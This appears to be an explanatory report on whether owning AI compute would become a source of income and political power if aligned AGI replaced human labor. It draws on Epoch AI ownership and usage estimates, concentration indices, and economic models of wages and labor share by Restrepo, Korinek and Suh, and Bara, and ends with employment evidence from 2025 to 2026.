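# Compute Ownership as a Source of Economic and Political Power When Aligned AI Replaces Labor

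## The argument, its assumptions, and who owns AI compute today

Compute is the computing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centers, that companies use to train and run AI systems. A company that owns a great deal of it today still has to hire people to decide what the machines should do and to do everything the machines cannot. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically valuable work given enough compute, would remove that need, so an owner of chips who also had AGI would own something close to a workforce.

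Some economists and writers on AI argue that if computers do the work, income will flow to whoever controls the computers, and that income may bring political influence. This argument has prompted proposals to cap how much compute one company may hold, tax compute, or spread its ownership among the public. Whether any of these proposals is worthwhile depends on whether the argument is sound, and any of its several steps could be wrong even if the others are right.

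### The argument step by step

1. AI systems reliably do what their operators intend.
2. Those systems can replace human workers in nearly all kinds of work.
3. Running them takes compute, and compute is scarce.
4. Whoever controls compute therefore controls labor.
5. Control of labor brings income and political power.

The argument assumes "easy alignment", meaning that AI systems do what their operators intend. Current alignment methods are imperfect, but the argument makes this assumption because it concerns a danger that would remain even if alignment succeeded. Much would depend on whom obedient systems obey, whereas legal ownership of the chips would matter little if the systems escaped their operators' control.

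Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn raw compute into any kind of useful work. AGI in this sense makes it feasible to automate every job, though some jobs might use more compute than they are worth. The definition also separates this knowledge from the compute it needs. Anyone who has a trained model can copy it at little cost, but a data center can't be copied, so the argument focuses on who owns chips rather than software. This assumes that good models are widely available. If one company had a far better model and kept it private, other chip owners would have only inferior AI labor, and the model would be the scarcer asset.

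Compute can be scarce in the sense the argument needs even while each unit of it does more every year. The premise requires only that a chip busy with one job cannot do another, and that people want more jobs done than the chips can handle. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, describes an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. The same newsletter reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. But demand for tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, appears to be rising much faster than supply, according to Sevilla in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, and the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026.

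An older, looser version of the argument covers all capital, including money. Rich people and companies find it surprisingly hard to turn money into results, because results depend on talented people, who are rare, hard for outsiders to recognise, and often motivated by things other than pay. AI workers would not pose these problems. Once one AI system had proved itself, anyone with enough chips could run a thousand copies, and none would hold out for a more interesting job. Money would then buy results directly, and people without money would lose their main source of bargaining power, which is their work.

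Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, gave a narrower version of the idea. In his model, the income of an AGI economy goes mostly to the owners of compute, and he closes by mentioning two possible responses. One is a universal income. The other, which he covers in a single sentence, is to treat compute "as a public resource", comparable to land, and share out what it earns. Fortune (2026) set that sentence beside a warning from Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, that AI could concentrate wealth among the companies and investors in a position to capture it. Fink's warning is about who owns shares in AI companies, while Restrepo's concern is who owns the machines themselves, which can be a very different matter.

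### Compute, and what it means to control it

Companies use AI chips to train models and to run them. Developers train a model by passing enormous quantities of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, changing the numbers little by little until the outputs improve. This produces a file that they can copy as often as they like. Running the model, or inference, means using that file to answer a question or carry out a task, and every use takes chip time.

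AI models perform labor during inference, when they are run, and a company with twice the chips can run roughly twice as many copies at once. Training creates the models, and the same chips can often be used for both training and inference. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half its compute for research and training and about half for inference in 2025, after devoting a larger share to research the year before.

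AI chips differ in speed, so counting them together requires a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used chip from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations (a simple kind of arithmetic common in AI) that a chip can do each second by the H100's peak of 1,979 trillion. Google's seventh-generation TPU chip can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 can do 1,299 trillion, so a million of those count as about 660,000.

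H100-equivalents are an imperfect measure of capacity for AI labor, because running a model often depends less on arithmetic than on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. Epoch AI cautions that its conversions are most accurate for training. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A company's share of the world's H100-equivalents is therefore only a rough guide to its share of the world's AI labor, and a fleet of newer chips may do much more work than the count suggests.

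The argument does not distinguish between several meanings of "controlling" compute. An owner holds title to the chips and can sell them, borrow against them or decide who uses them next. A renter pays to use chips and chooses what to run on them until the contract ends. Whoever has operational control of the model can set its instructions, limit what it will do and shut it off.

One company may fill all these roles, but often they are split between companies. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center that was once the world's largest for AI, and Anthropic as its user. SpaceXAI is the AI business that Elon Musk founded as xAI and that SpaceX later absorbed. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and runs them on its own machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that OpenAI may have no operational control over those machines and so may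 be unable to switch them to its own research. Anthropic also sells its models through cloud companies, but it pays for the compute, counts all the revenue as its own and then gives the cloud companies a share.

Customers can also direct AI labor without owning any chips. A law firm that pays by the token to have AI review contracts commands that labor for as long as it pays, much as a firm that hires temporary staff commands theirs. The step from controlling compute to controlling labor therefore needs a qualification. Day to day, whoever has the right to decide what runs directs the AI labor, and that is frequently not the owner of the chips. The owner's power matters mainly when the parties set a price, when the lease runs out, or when one of them decides to break the contract.

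### Who owns the chips

Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, called hyperscalers because they build data centers on the largest scale, together held 71 percent of it in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reported in April that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total. Almost 4 million of that came from TPUs, with a plausible range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The other hyperscalers had bought most of their computing power from Nvidia. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the total.

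Holdings drop quickly after the hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips), had about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that SpaceXAI had about 550,000. Dozens of smaller neoclouds follow, along with what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" projects, which foreign governments support and which made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI notes that companies seem to own most of these projects, despite the label.

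There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch has to infer who owns them. It starts from Nvidia's statements to investors that its biggest cloud customers bring in around half of its data center revenue. It divides that half among the companies using estimates from outside analysts, who gave Microsoft by far the largest share, and checks the result against each company's reported spending on buildings and equipment. For 2025, this check led Epoch to raise Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue from about 11 to about 13 percent, because Meta's spending had grown too fast for the lower figure to be believable. Epoch also raises big buyers' chip counts by 3 to 6 percent, because they pay 5 to 10 percent less per chip and so get more chips per dollar than the average customer. Ownership of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips is simpler to estimate, since through 2025 the companies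 that designed them also kept them. For most owners, Epoch runs the calculation many times with varied inputs and publishes the median result with a range around it.

Some of the remaining uncertainty is about facts. Epoch estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, which the official Chinese figure leaves out. Some chips that have been sold are also not yet running. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were in operation if it takes three months to get a chip running, or about 12 million if it takes six.

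It is also unclear what counts as ownership. Epoch assigns chips to companies informally, without strict legal tests. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer site in Memphis, and Meta will share ownership of its planned Hyperion data center. Even a data center that a technology company owns outright may be collateral for a loan. A law that capped or taxed holdings would need a stricter definition of ownership to cover these arrangements.

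The shares are also becoming outdated. Epoch left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data were not final, and the stock of chips has grown a great deal since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new capacity doubles every nine months. Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 (You, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). That equals two-fifths of all the compute Google owned at the end of 2025.

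Google may not keep all of the new TPUs. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch expected it to receive about 600,000 chips in 2026. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, those chips would equal nearly 1.4 million H100s, more than CoreWeave's whole fleet at the end of 2025. The 71 percent figure may have risen or fallen by several percentage points.

### Who uses them

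The companies best known for AI mostly rent their compute. Epoch published its first systematic estimates of compute use in September 2026, covering five leading developers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
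| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company, plus some rental |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

OpenAI may well have had access to more compute than any other developer, while owning very little of the hardware. Google owned nearly three times as much as OpenAI used, but about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and Google uses some of the rest to select search results and advertisements. Companies that own large amounts of compute also rent it from others. Meta has leases with Google and CoreWeave, Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers, and Google has become a customer of SpaceX.

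The five developers' fleets total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the 16 million probably in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) similarly concluded in May that the leading developers used less than half. Smaller developers and users of openly published models account for some of the rest. Much of it runs recommendation systems, such as the one that decides what appears in an Instagram feed. None of this is labor in the argument's sense. But many of the chips could run AI workers if that paid better, so it seems right to count them as potential labor.

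Most of the world's AI compute may not stay outside the leading developers for long. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. In a simple case from Epoch, the top two developers start with 20 percent of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the world total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and such growth would take a great deal of money, but the leading developers have been getting it. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

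If that continues, two companies could end up directing most of the world's AI labor on machines they rent from five others. A rule that covered only ownership would not reach the two renters, and the five owners could still choose the next renters if a rule covered only use.

### How concentrated is ownership?

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. Squaring gives big companies extra weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred companies with one percent each score 100. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when the index exceeds 1,800.

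Take round holdings for the five hyperscalers that fit Epoch's totals for late 2025, out of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents:

| Holding (millions) | Share (percent) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 625 |
| 3.5 | 17.5 | 306 |
| 2.5 | 12.5 | 156 |
| 2.25 | 11.25 | 127 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 |
| **14.25** | **71.25** | **1,239** |

The remaining owners add little to the index. CoreWeave's 4.3 percent adds 18 points and SpaceXAI's 2.75 percent adds 8. China is not a single owner, but counting it as one would add 25. The last 17 percent or so belongs to dozens of companies, probably none of them larger than CoreWeave, so together they can add at most about 72. The index for the whole world therefore lies between 1,265 and 1,360.

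Rounding does not change the result. Epoch puts Google's share at about 25 percent and Meta's at 11.5 percent, or 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Squared and added, those shares give 757 points. The five hyperscalers together hold 71 percent, which leaves 34.5 percent for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. An even split among those three would bring the five-company total to 1,154. The most uneven split in which no company exceeds Google, with 25 percent for one, 9.5 percent for another and none for the third, would bring it to about 1,470. The total stays under 1,600 even after adding every smaller owner on the least favorable assumptions.

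By the standard that antitrust agencies apply to ordinary markets, ownership of compute was not highly concentrated at the end of 2025, but it was close. Merging the two largest fleets in the table would add 2 × 25 × 17.5 = 875 points to the index, raising it to well over 2,000.

This number offers little reassurance because it depends heavily on what counts as the market. If only the five leading developers' models are good enough to replace skilled workers, the relevant market is the compute those developers use, and the shares in the table of users give an index of about 2,220. That figure probably overstates concentration, since it ignores every other developer, including Chinese ones, and openly published models are not far behind the leaders. It is still the more relevant figure for anyone who expects the best models to do most of the work.

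The index also ignores ownership ties between companies. Large investment funds hold shares in all five hyperscalers, and the hyperscalers have bought stakes in their own cloud customers. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes how big technology companies have built up stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes with compute as part of the payment. None of these stakes gives the holder control, and Siegler reads them as hedges against the failure of the companies' own AI work. The stakes affect income more than control. A cloud company with shares in a developer profits from that developer's success even when the developer rents its chips from a rival.

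Long contracts, however, reduce an owner's control over its compute. Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its newest TPUs and kept no right to take them back, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported in 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026). SemiAnalysis calls this a structural mistake that left Google short of compute for training its own models. An index of ownership still counts those chips as Google's, even though Google could not use them. Anthropic also leases all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for a combined cost of up to $15 billion a year.

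Concentration is highest further up the supply chain, among chip designers. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 65 percent of the world total, and Google's TPUs made up nearly 20 percent. Those two designers alone give a concentration index of about 4,600. Nvidia sells its chips and, as far as Epoch knows, runs few of them itself, so it does not direct the labor they perform. But it decides who gets new chips and at what price, and because the stock grows so quickly, new chips soon outnumber old ones. So far Nvidia has used that position to spread ownership, investing in neoclouds and helping them grow so that a handful of hyperscalers cannot dominate the market for its chips.

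## How compute replaces workers and what happens to wages

Restrepo builds his model from individual kinds of work, such as drafting contracts or caring for patients. People can do each kind, computers can do it, or the two can share it. The amount that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

Here L is hours of human labor, Q is the compute that firms assign to the work, and α is the compute needed to replace one human hour. If α is 10, 50 units of compute do as much work as five hours of human labor. Until someone knows how to automate a kind of work, its α is infinite, and adding compute replaces no labor. With AGI, α is finite for every kind of work, though it may be enormous for some.

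The same equation covers physical work. Restrepo assumes that computers can operate whatever machines a job requires, and where necessary he treats Q as a bundle of compute and energy. This keeps the model simple, but it means that owners of robots and power plants are counted as owners of compute. He also assumes that the world's compute grows without limit while the number of workers stays the same, and most of his results follow from this difference in growth.

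### Which work computers take over

Restrepo divides work by whether growth depends on it. Work is a bottleneck if total output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work or the value of one more hour of it does too. His examples include feeding people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, science and national security. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both its amount and the value of another hour stay below some ceiling. He suggests hospitality, the arts, design, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics.

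In the model, AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people grew food, for example, the food supply would stop growing while everything else became more plentiful, so an extra hour of farm work would become more and more valuable. Replacing that hour takes a fixed amount of compute, α, so the hour would eventually be worth more than the compute, and someone would automate it. Supplementary work may never become that valuable, so firms may leave it to people permanently even though they know how to automate it.

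This changes how people and computers combine. Today a better computer often makes an accountant more productive, and therefore more valuable. Once compute does some of every kind of bottleneck work, an hour of human labor is worth exactly the compute it saves, and the two simply add up. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + human compute)

where A is the output from one more unit of compute, and human compute is the compute it would take to replace everybody's work. Supplementary work that people keep adds another term, which does not grow with compute.

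*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from economic history. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and wages stayed near subsistence. Then machines and technology multiplied while the number of workers grew slowly. Labor became the scarce input, and its average return rose about 20-fold. If AI and robots can substitute for labor, people can manufacture the scarce input, and workers lose the advantage that scarcity gave them.

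### What people would earn

The compute-equivalent of a skill, or CEU(s) for a skill s, is the compute needed to replace a person with that skill in the most compute-hungry task they can do. The hardest task to automate sets the figure because that is where people earn the most. If replacing a translator's cooking took more compute than replacing her translations, she would do better as a cook. Her wage would tend to

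W(s) = A × CEU(s)

Employers would not pay workers more than A × CEU(s), the cost of the compute that could do the same work, and competition between employers would keep them from paying less. The exception is supplementary work that firms never automate, which would pay less than A × CEU(s) because firms would profit from automating it if wages were higher.

In a hypothetical economy, each unit of output takes one hour of paperwork and one hour of care, and people have 100 hours to offer. AI needs 1 unit of compute to replace an hour of paperwork and 10 to replace an hour of care. Without AI, people split their time evenly and produce 50 units of output. With AGI, they all move into care, where each hour they work saves 10 units of compute, and AI does the paperwork and the remaining care.

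| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labor share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 182 | 91 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 9,182 | 91 | 1 |

AI needs 11 units of compute to produce one unit of output by itself, so a unit of compute is worth 1/11 of a unit of output, and an hour of care is worth 10/11, or about 0.91. That is nearly twice the original wage of 0.5, but the wage never rises again, however much compute the economy adds. All further growth goes to the owners of compute, so the labor share, the part of national income paid for work, falls toward zero.

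### Why comparative advantage does not prevent this

Economists often answer fears about automation with comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still hires the assistant, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. Compute is limited too, so perhaps AI should specialize in what it does best and people should do the rest.

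This is partly true in the invented economy. People have a comparative advantage in care, and all of them do paid care work. But with 10,000 units of compute, AI does 900 of the 1,000 hours of care. If AI did only paperwork, output would be stuck at 100 units, because people can supply only 100 hours of care and extra paperwork would be useless without more care.

Restrepo points out that comparative advantage doesn't require both sides to specialize. In David Ricardo's original example with two countries and two goods, at least one country specializes. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative price. An AGI economy with a great deal of compute corresponds to the large country. Comparative advantage gives people useful work, but it doesn't stop their share of income from shrinking.

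### How quickly the labor share could fall

In Restrepo's model, the labor share after AGI cannot exceed

human compute / (total compute + human compute)

To calculate the bound, he uses estimates of how many operations a human brain performs each second. He gives a range of 10^16 to 10^18 in one place and 10^15 to 10^18 in another. Suppose there are 5 billion workers and replacing each one takes 10^16 operations per second. Human compute is then 5 × 10^25. If total compute is 10^22, the bound is 99.98 percent, which rules out almost nothing, but at 10^27 it falls to about 5 percent.

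At the end of 2025, the world's compute was already slightly above the lower of those two totals. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, which together can perform about 4 × 10^22 8-bit operations per second at peak. The last column of the table below starts from that figure and assumes that compute doubles every nine months, roughly its recent pace.

| Operations per second to replace one worker | Bound at 10^22 (percent) | Bound at 10^27 (percent) | Years after 2025 until the bound reaches 50 percent |
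|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 99.8 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 10^16 | 99.98 | 5 | 8 |
| 10^17 | 99.998 | 33 | 10 |
| 10^18 | 99.9998 | 83 | 13 |

With compute at 10^27, the labor share could still be higher than today's level of around two-thirds, or it could have almost vanished, depending on the estimate for the brain. The estimate has much less effect on when the labor share falls. If compute keeps doubling at the same rate, a brain estimate ten times higher delays the fall by only two and a half years. Slower growth in compute would change the dates far more than a better brain estimate would. The dates also assume that AGI exists by then. Without it, some work has an infinite α and the bound does not apply.

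The brain may also be the wrong benchmark, since AI does not have to imitate a brain to do a job. The benchmark should be the compute that the best available software needs. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) cites estimates of 10^11 to 10^13 operations per second for a model like GPT-4 working on reasoning tasks. If 10^13 were enough to replace a worker completely, human compute would be 5 × 10^22, close to the capacity of the world's chips at the end of 2025, and the bound would have been about 56 percent at that time. GPT-4 could not do anyone's whole job, so this is not an estimate of the actual labor share, but better software could lower the share sooner than the table suggests.

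### A smaller share of a larger income

Wages can rise even as labor's share of income falls. In the invented economy, labor's share drops from 100 to 1 percent while wages nearly double. Restrepo proves a general version of this, in which total wages never fall below their level before AI arrived.

In his proof, some workers move to a hypothetical zone without AI, where they produce things for one another exactly as before and earn their old wages. If they earned less in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, which cannot happen in a market that already allocates workers efficiently. Workers as a group must therefore earn at least as much in the AI economy as they did before.

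In Restrepo's model, if chips could replace people for much less than their wages, firms would bid up the price of compute until workers as a group earned at least their old wages. Suppose that renting an H100 costs $2 an hour and that replacing a worker takes 10^16 operations per second, or about five H100s. The worker could then charge no more than about $10 an hour. At 10^15 operations per second, the limit would be about $1, far below what most people in rich countries earn. In the model, the rental price would then rise above $2, which would raise the limit.

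All this holds only if compute and labor are the only scarce inputs. Workers who wanted to live without AI would still need farmland and energy, and data centers and automated farms might outbid them for both. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof then fails, but he replies that AI would also help expand the supply of such resources, and that the sum of wages and returns to land would still rise. That sum could rise even if wages fell, so the second point is less reassuring for workers who own no land.

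The guarantee also covers only total wages. People whose skills take little compute to replace can lose while others gain. The path to AGI matters too, and Restrepo distinguishes two extreme cases. If AI can already do the work but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, workers have time to move to other tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, each breakthrough can suddenly cut the pay of everyone who did the work it automates.

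For the second case, suppose the invented economy has 10,000 units of compute, but AI can do only paperwork. People provide all the care, and output is 100 units. Because care is the only scarce input, people receive all the output, a wage of 1 unit per hour. Once AI can also provide care, output rises to 1,000 units and the wage falls to 0.91. That is still well above the 0.5 people earned before AI, but they lose the extra pay they received while only people could provide care.

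Wages may also keep rising if AI does research. Restrepo adds scientific work to the model and assumes that new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. If compute grows at a rate g, technology grows at a rate g/β in the long run, where a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Better technology raises the output of both people and chips, so wages grow at the same rate as technology. If compute grew 20 percent a year and β were 2, wages would grow 10 percent a year and output 30 percent. Workers would become rich by today's standards within a generation, although labor's share of income would still tend to zero.

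### How wages could rise and then collapse

Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no compute. Today's workers earn much more than they would without machines, so his guarantee could hold even if AGI made them poorer than they are now. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows how this could happen.

In this model, work consists of many small tasks, ranked by the compute needed to automate them. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one is of little use without more of the others. Over time, machines become able to do more of these tasks, starting with those that need the least compute. At first this raises wages, because machines make the economy more productive and people concentrate on the remaining tasks, where their work is scarce. But as fewer tasks remain, the whole workforce crowds into them, and human work stops being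 scarce.

Wages fall to the same level as the return on capital once the fraction of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labor, measured in equivalent units. With equal amounts of both, the threshold is half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labor, it is 10/11, or about 91 percent. In one example with that much capital, wage growth accelerates until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. Wages start to fall sharply at about 83 percent and lose about 85 percent of their value. Workers in such an economy could see years of healthy pay rises just before the collapse, so rising wages today are poor evidence against a future collapse.

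Korinek and Suh also simulate the future from a starting point that resembles today's economy, with a labor share of 66 percent. Their chosen parameters imply that the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5 after full automation, a drop of nearly two-thirds. In their model, people would also earn 0.5 with no machines at all, so the drop is consistent with Restrepo's result that wages end up no lower than they would have been without machines.

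Wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation, because new capital makes labor relatively scarce again and pushes wages up. In a simulation where machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, investment keeps pace, and wages and output both grow by about 2 percent a year throughout. If full automation arrives after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it arrives after five years, they collapse in about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labor scarce in the remaining tasks.

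Limited natural resources make the outcome worse for workers. When Korinek and Suh add an input whose supply cannot grow, such as minerals, and give it a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow scenario. Automated research has the opposite effect and can make wages grow faster and faster after the initial collapse. The two would probably operate together, but the paper does not model the combination.

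A government could also protect wages by slowing automation. In the 20-year scenario, holding automation back from about year 14 keeps wages growing exponentially. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output it could have produced. At that point, it would be much cheaper to let AI do the work and compensate the workers, if someone could make the people who receive the income share it.

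### Physical work

The labor share would not fall to zero if machines could never do some essential work, and physical work is the obvious candidate. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find effortless, such as walking or picking things up, can be much harder to automate than tasks they find difficult, such as arithmetic. Bara cites estimates that dexterous robots need 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second to react in real time, at least a hundred times as many as reasoning requires.

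He divides Restrepo's economy into cognitive and physical work and assumes that each accounts for a fixed share of the value of output. If at least one essential physical task can never be automated, people keep the entire share from physical work, however much compute the economy acquires. When physical work accounts for half of output, the labor share settles at 50 percent, and wages then grow as fast as output.

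This result depends heavily on the fixed split. If cognitive and physical work were harder to substitute for each other, physical work would become more valuable as AI made cognitive work cheap, and labor's share could approach 100 percent. If they were easier to substitute, labor's share could fall to zero even if people did all the physical work.

If automating physical tasks takes a finite amount of compute, however large, people keep those tasks only until there is enough compute, unless compute stops growing first. In Bara's numerical example, AI takes over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92, when the labor share reaches zero. But the example has only about 500,000 full-time workers, and it understates the world's compute by a factor of about 30 million because it treats 10^22 operations per second as 10^22 operations per year. With 5 billion workers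 and the correct units, AI takes over physical work after about 52 years if compute grows by 22 percent a year, as Bara assumes, or after about 11 years if it grows 2.6-fold a year, as it did recently.

Physical work therefore looks like only a temporary source of income for workers. That income could last longer than these figures suggest, because someone also has to build billions of robots, and chips alone cannot speed that up.

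### Work that people want other people to do

People may keep some jobs because customers prefer a human to do them. Ben Thompson's *AI and the Human Condition*, published in Stratechery, argues this in reply to an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, who claim that robots will eventually bring nearly all income to the owners of capital. Thompson thinks that people will still prefer humans as artists, podcasters and lovers, and that cheap AI art will make human art more valuable because of who made it. He also notes that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81 percent in 1810 to about 1 percent two centuries later, and that nobody could have imagined the jobs that replaced farm work.

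The farming comparison is the weaker part of his case. Displaced farm workers moved into factory and office jobs that machines could not do, whereas AGI could do new jobs as soon as anyone thought of them. Korinek and Suh add that jobs that look new usually combine old tasks in new ways. Writing prompts for AI, for instance, consists of deciding what is wanted, writing, reading and judging the result, all of which people did long before AI.

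The preference for human workers is harder to dismiss. Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for a missing "human touch". He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour, and whether parents would keep a sick child away from a much better AI doctor. In the model, the human touch means a higher α, the amount of compute needed to replace human work.

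His examples favor his argument because patients mostly care about getting better. Someone who goes to a concert to hear a particular singer, or wants a drawing because her daughter made it, cares partly that a person did it. No amount of compute can supply that, so α is infinite. Whether this preserves a labor share depends on how people spend their money as they grow richer. Labor would keep receiving about 10 percent of income if people always spent 10 percent of theirs on things that only people can provide, but its share would shrink toward zero if they spent a fixed amount while their incomes kept growing.

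Even a steady 10 percent might support only a few people well. Millions can listen to one podcast, so a preference for human voices does not create millions of podcasting jobs. Personal services such as waiting tables or teaching music would employ more people, since each worker can serve only a few customers at a time. Many of those customers would live on income from capital, so workers would depend on owners' spending.

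Society may also reserve some jobs for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. With enough of them, wages can keep growing even after full automation becomes possible. But they doubt that all such jobs would last. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify letting humans keep ruling on people's freedom. Customers might also one day be unable to tell a robot from a person.

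### How far replacement has gone by late 2026

AI's ability to do whole pieces of paid work has grown very quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay or that professionals had made as samples of their work, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. The typical project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours. The agents received the same instructions and files as the professionals, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept each result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects.

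By mid-2026 the best score had risen to 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That was more than six times the best score when the index was released less than a year earlier, and nearly twice the second-best model's 8.3 percent.

The index leaves out physical work, projects that require talking to a client, and work whose results take time to appear, so a score of 15.8 percent does not mean that AI could do 15.8 percent of jobs, or even of office work. A freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they want and respond when they change their minds.

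The mid-2026 tests also give a rough idea of α. The Center for AI Safety found that projects which had taken people longer were no harder for AI. Current models could finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still failed to transcribe music or test a fast-moving game. The center allowed the best model up to $150 of AI use per project, not far below the $200 that a person's work on the typical project cost. At such prices, AI could do a job and still save the customer little, as the economic model allows.

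Employment has changed far less than AI's abilities. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analyzed payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Employment at the firms in their sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

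Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the 40 percent of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is now 19 percent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others. In July 2025 that gap was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap. The decline among young workers is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people use it mainly to assist their own work.

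Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data, and the exposed occupations were already following a somewhat different path before ChatGPT. But it persists when they exclude technology companies and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, mentions other studies in the United States and Britain that also found less hiring of young workers in exposed jobs.

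Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no evidence in American unemployment figures that AI had displaced recent graduates. Their unemployment rate did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either.

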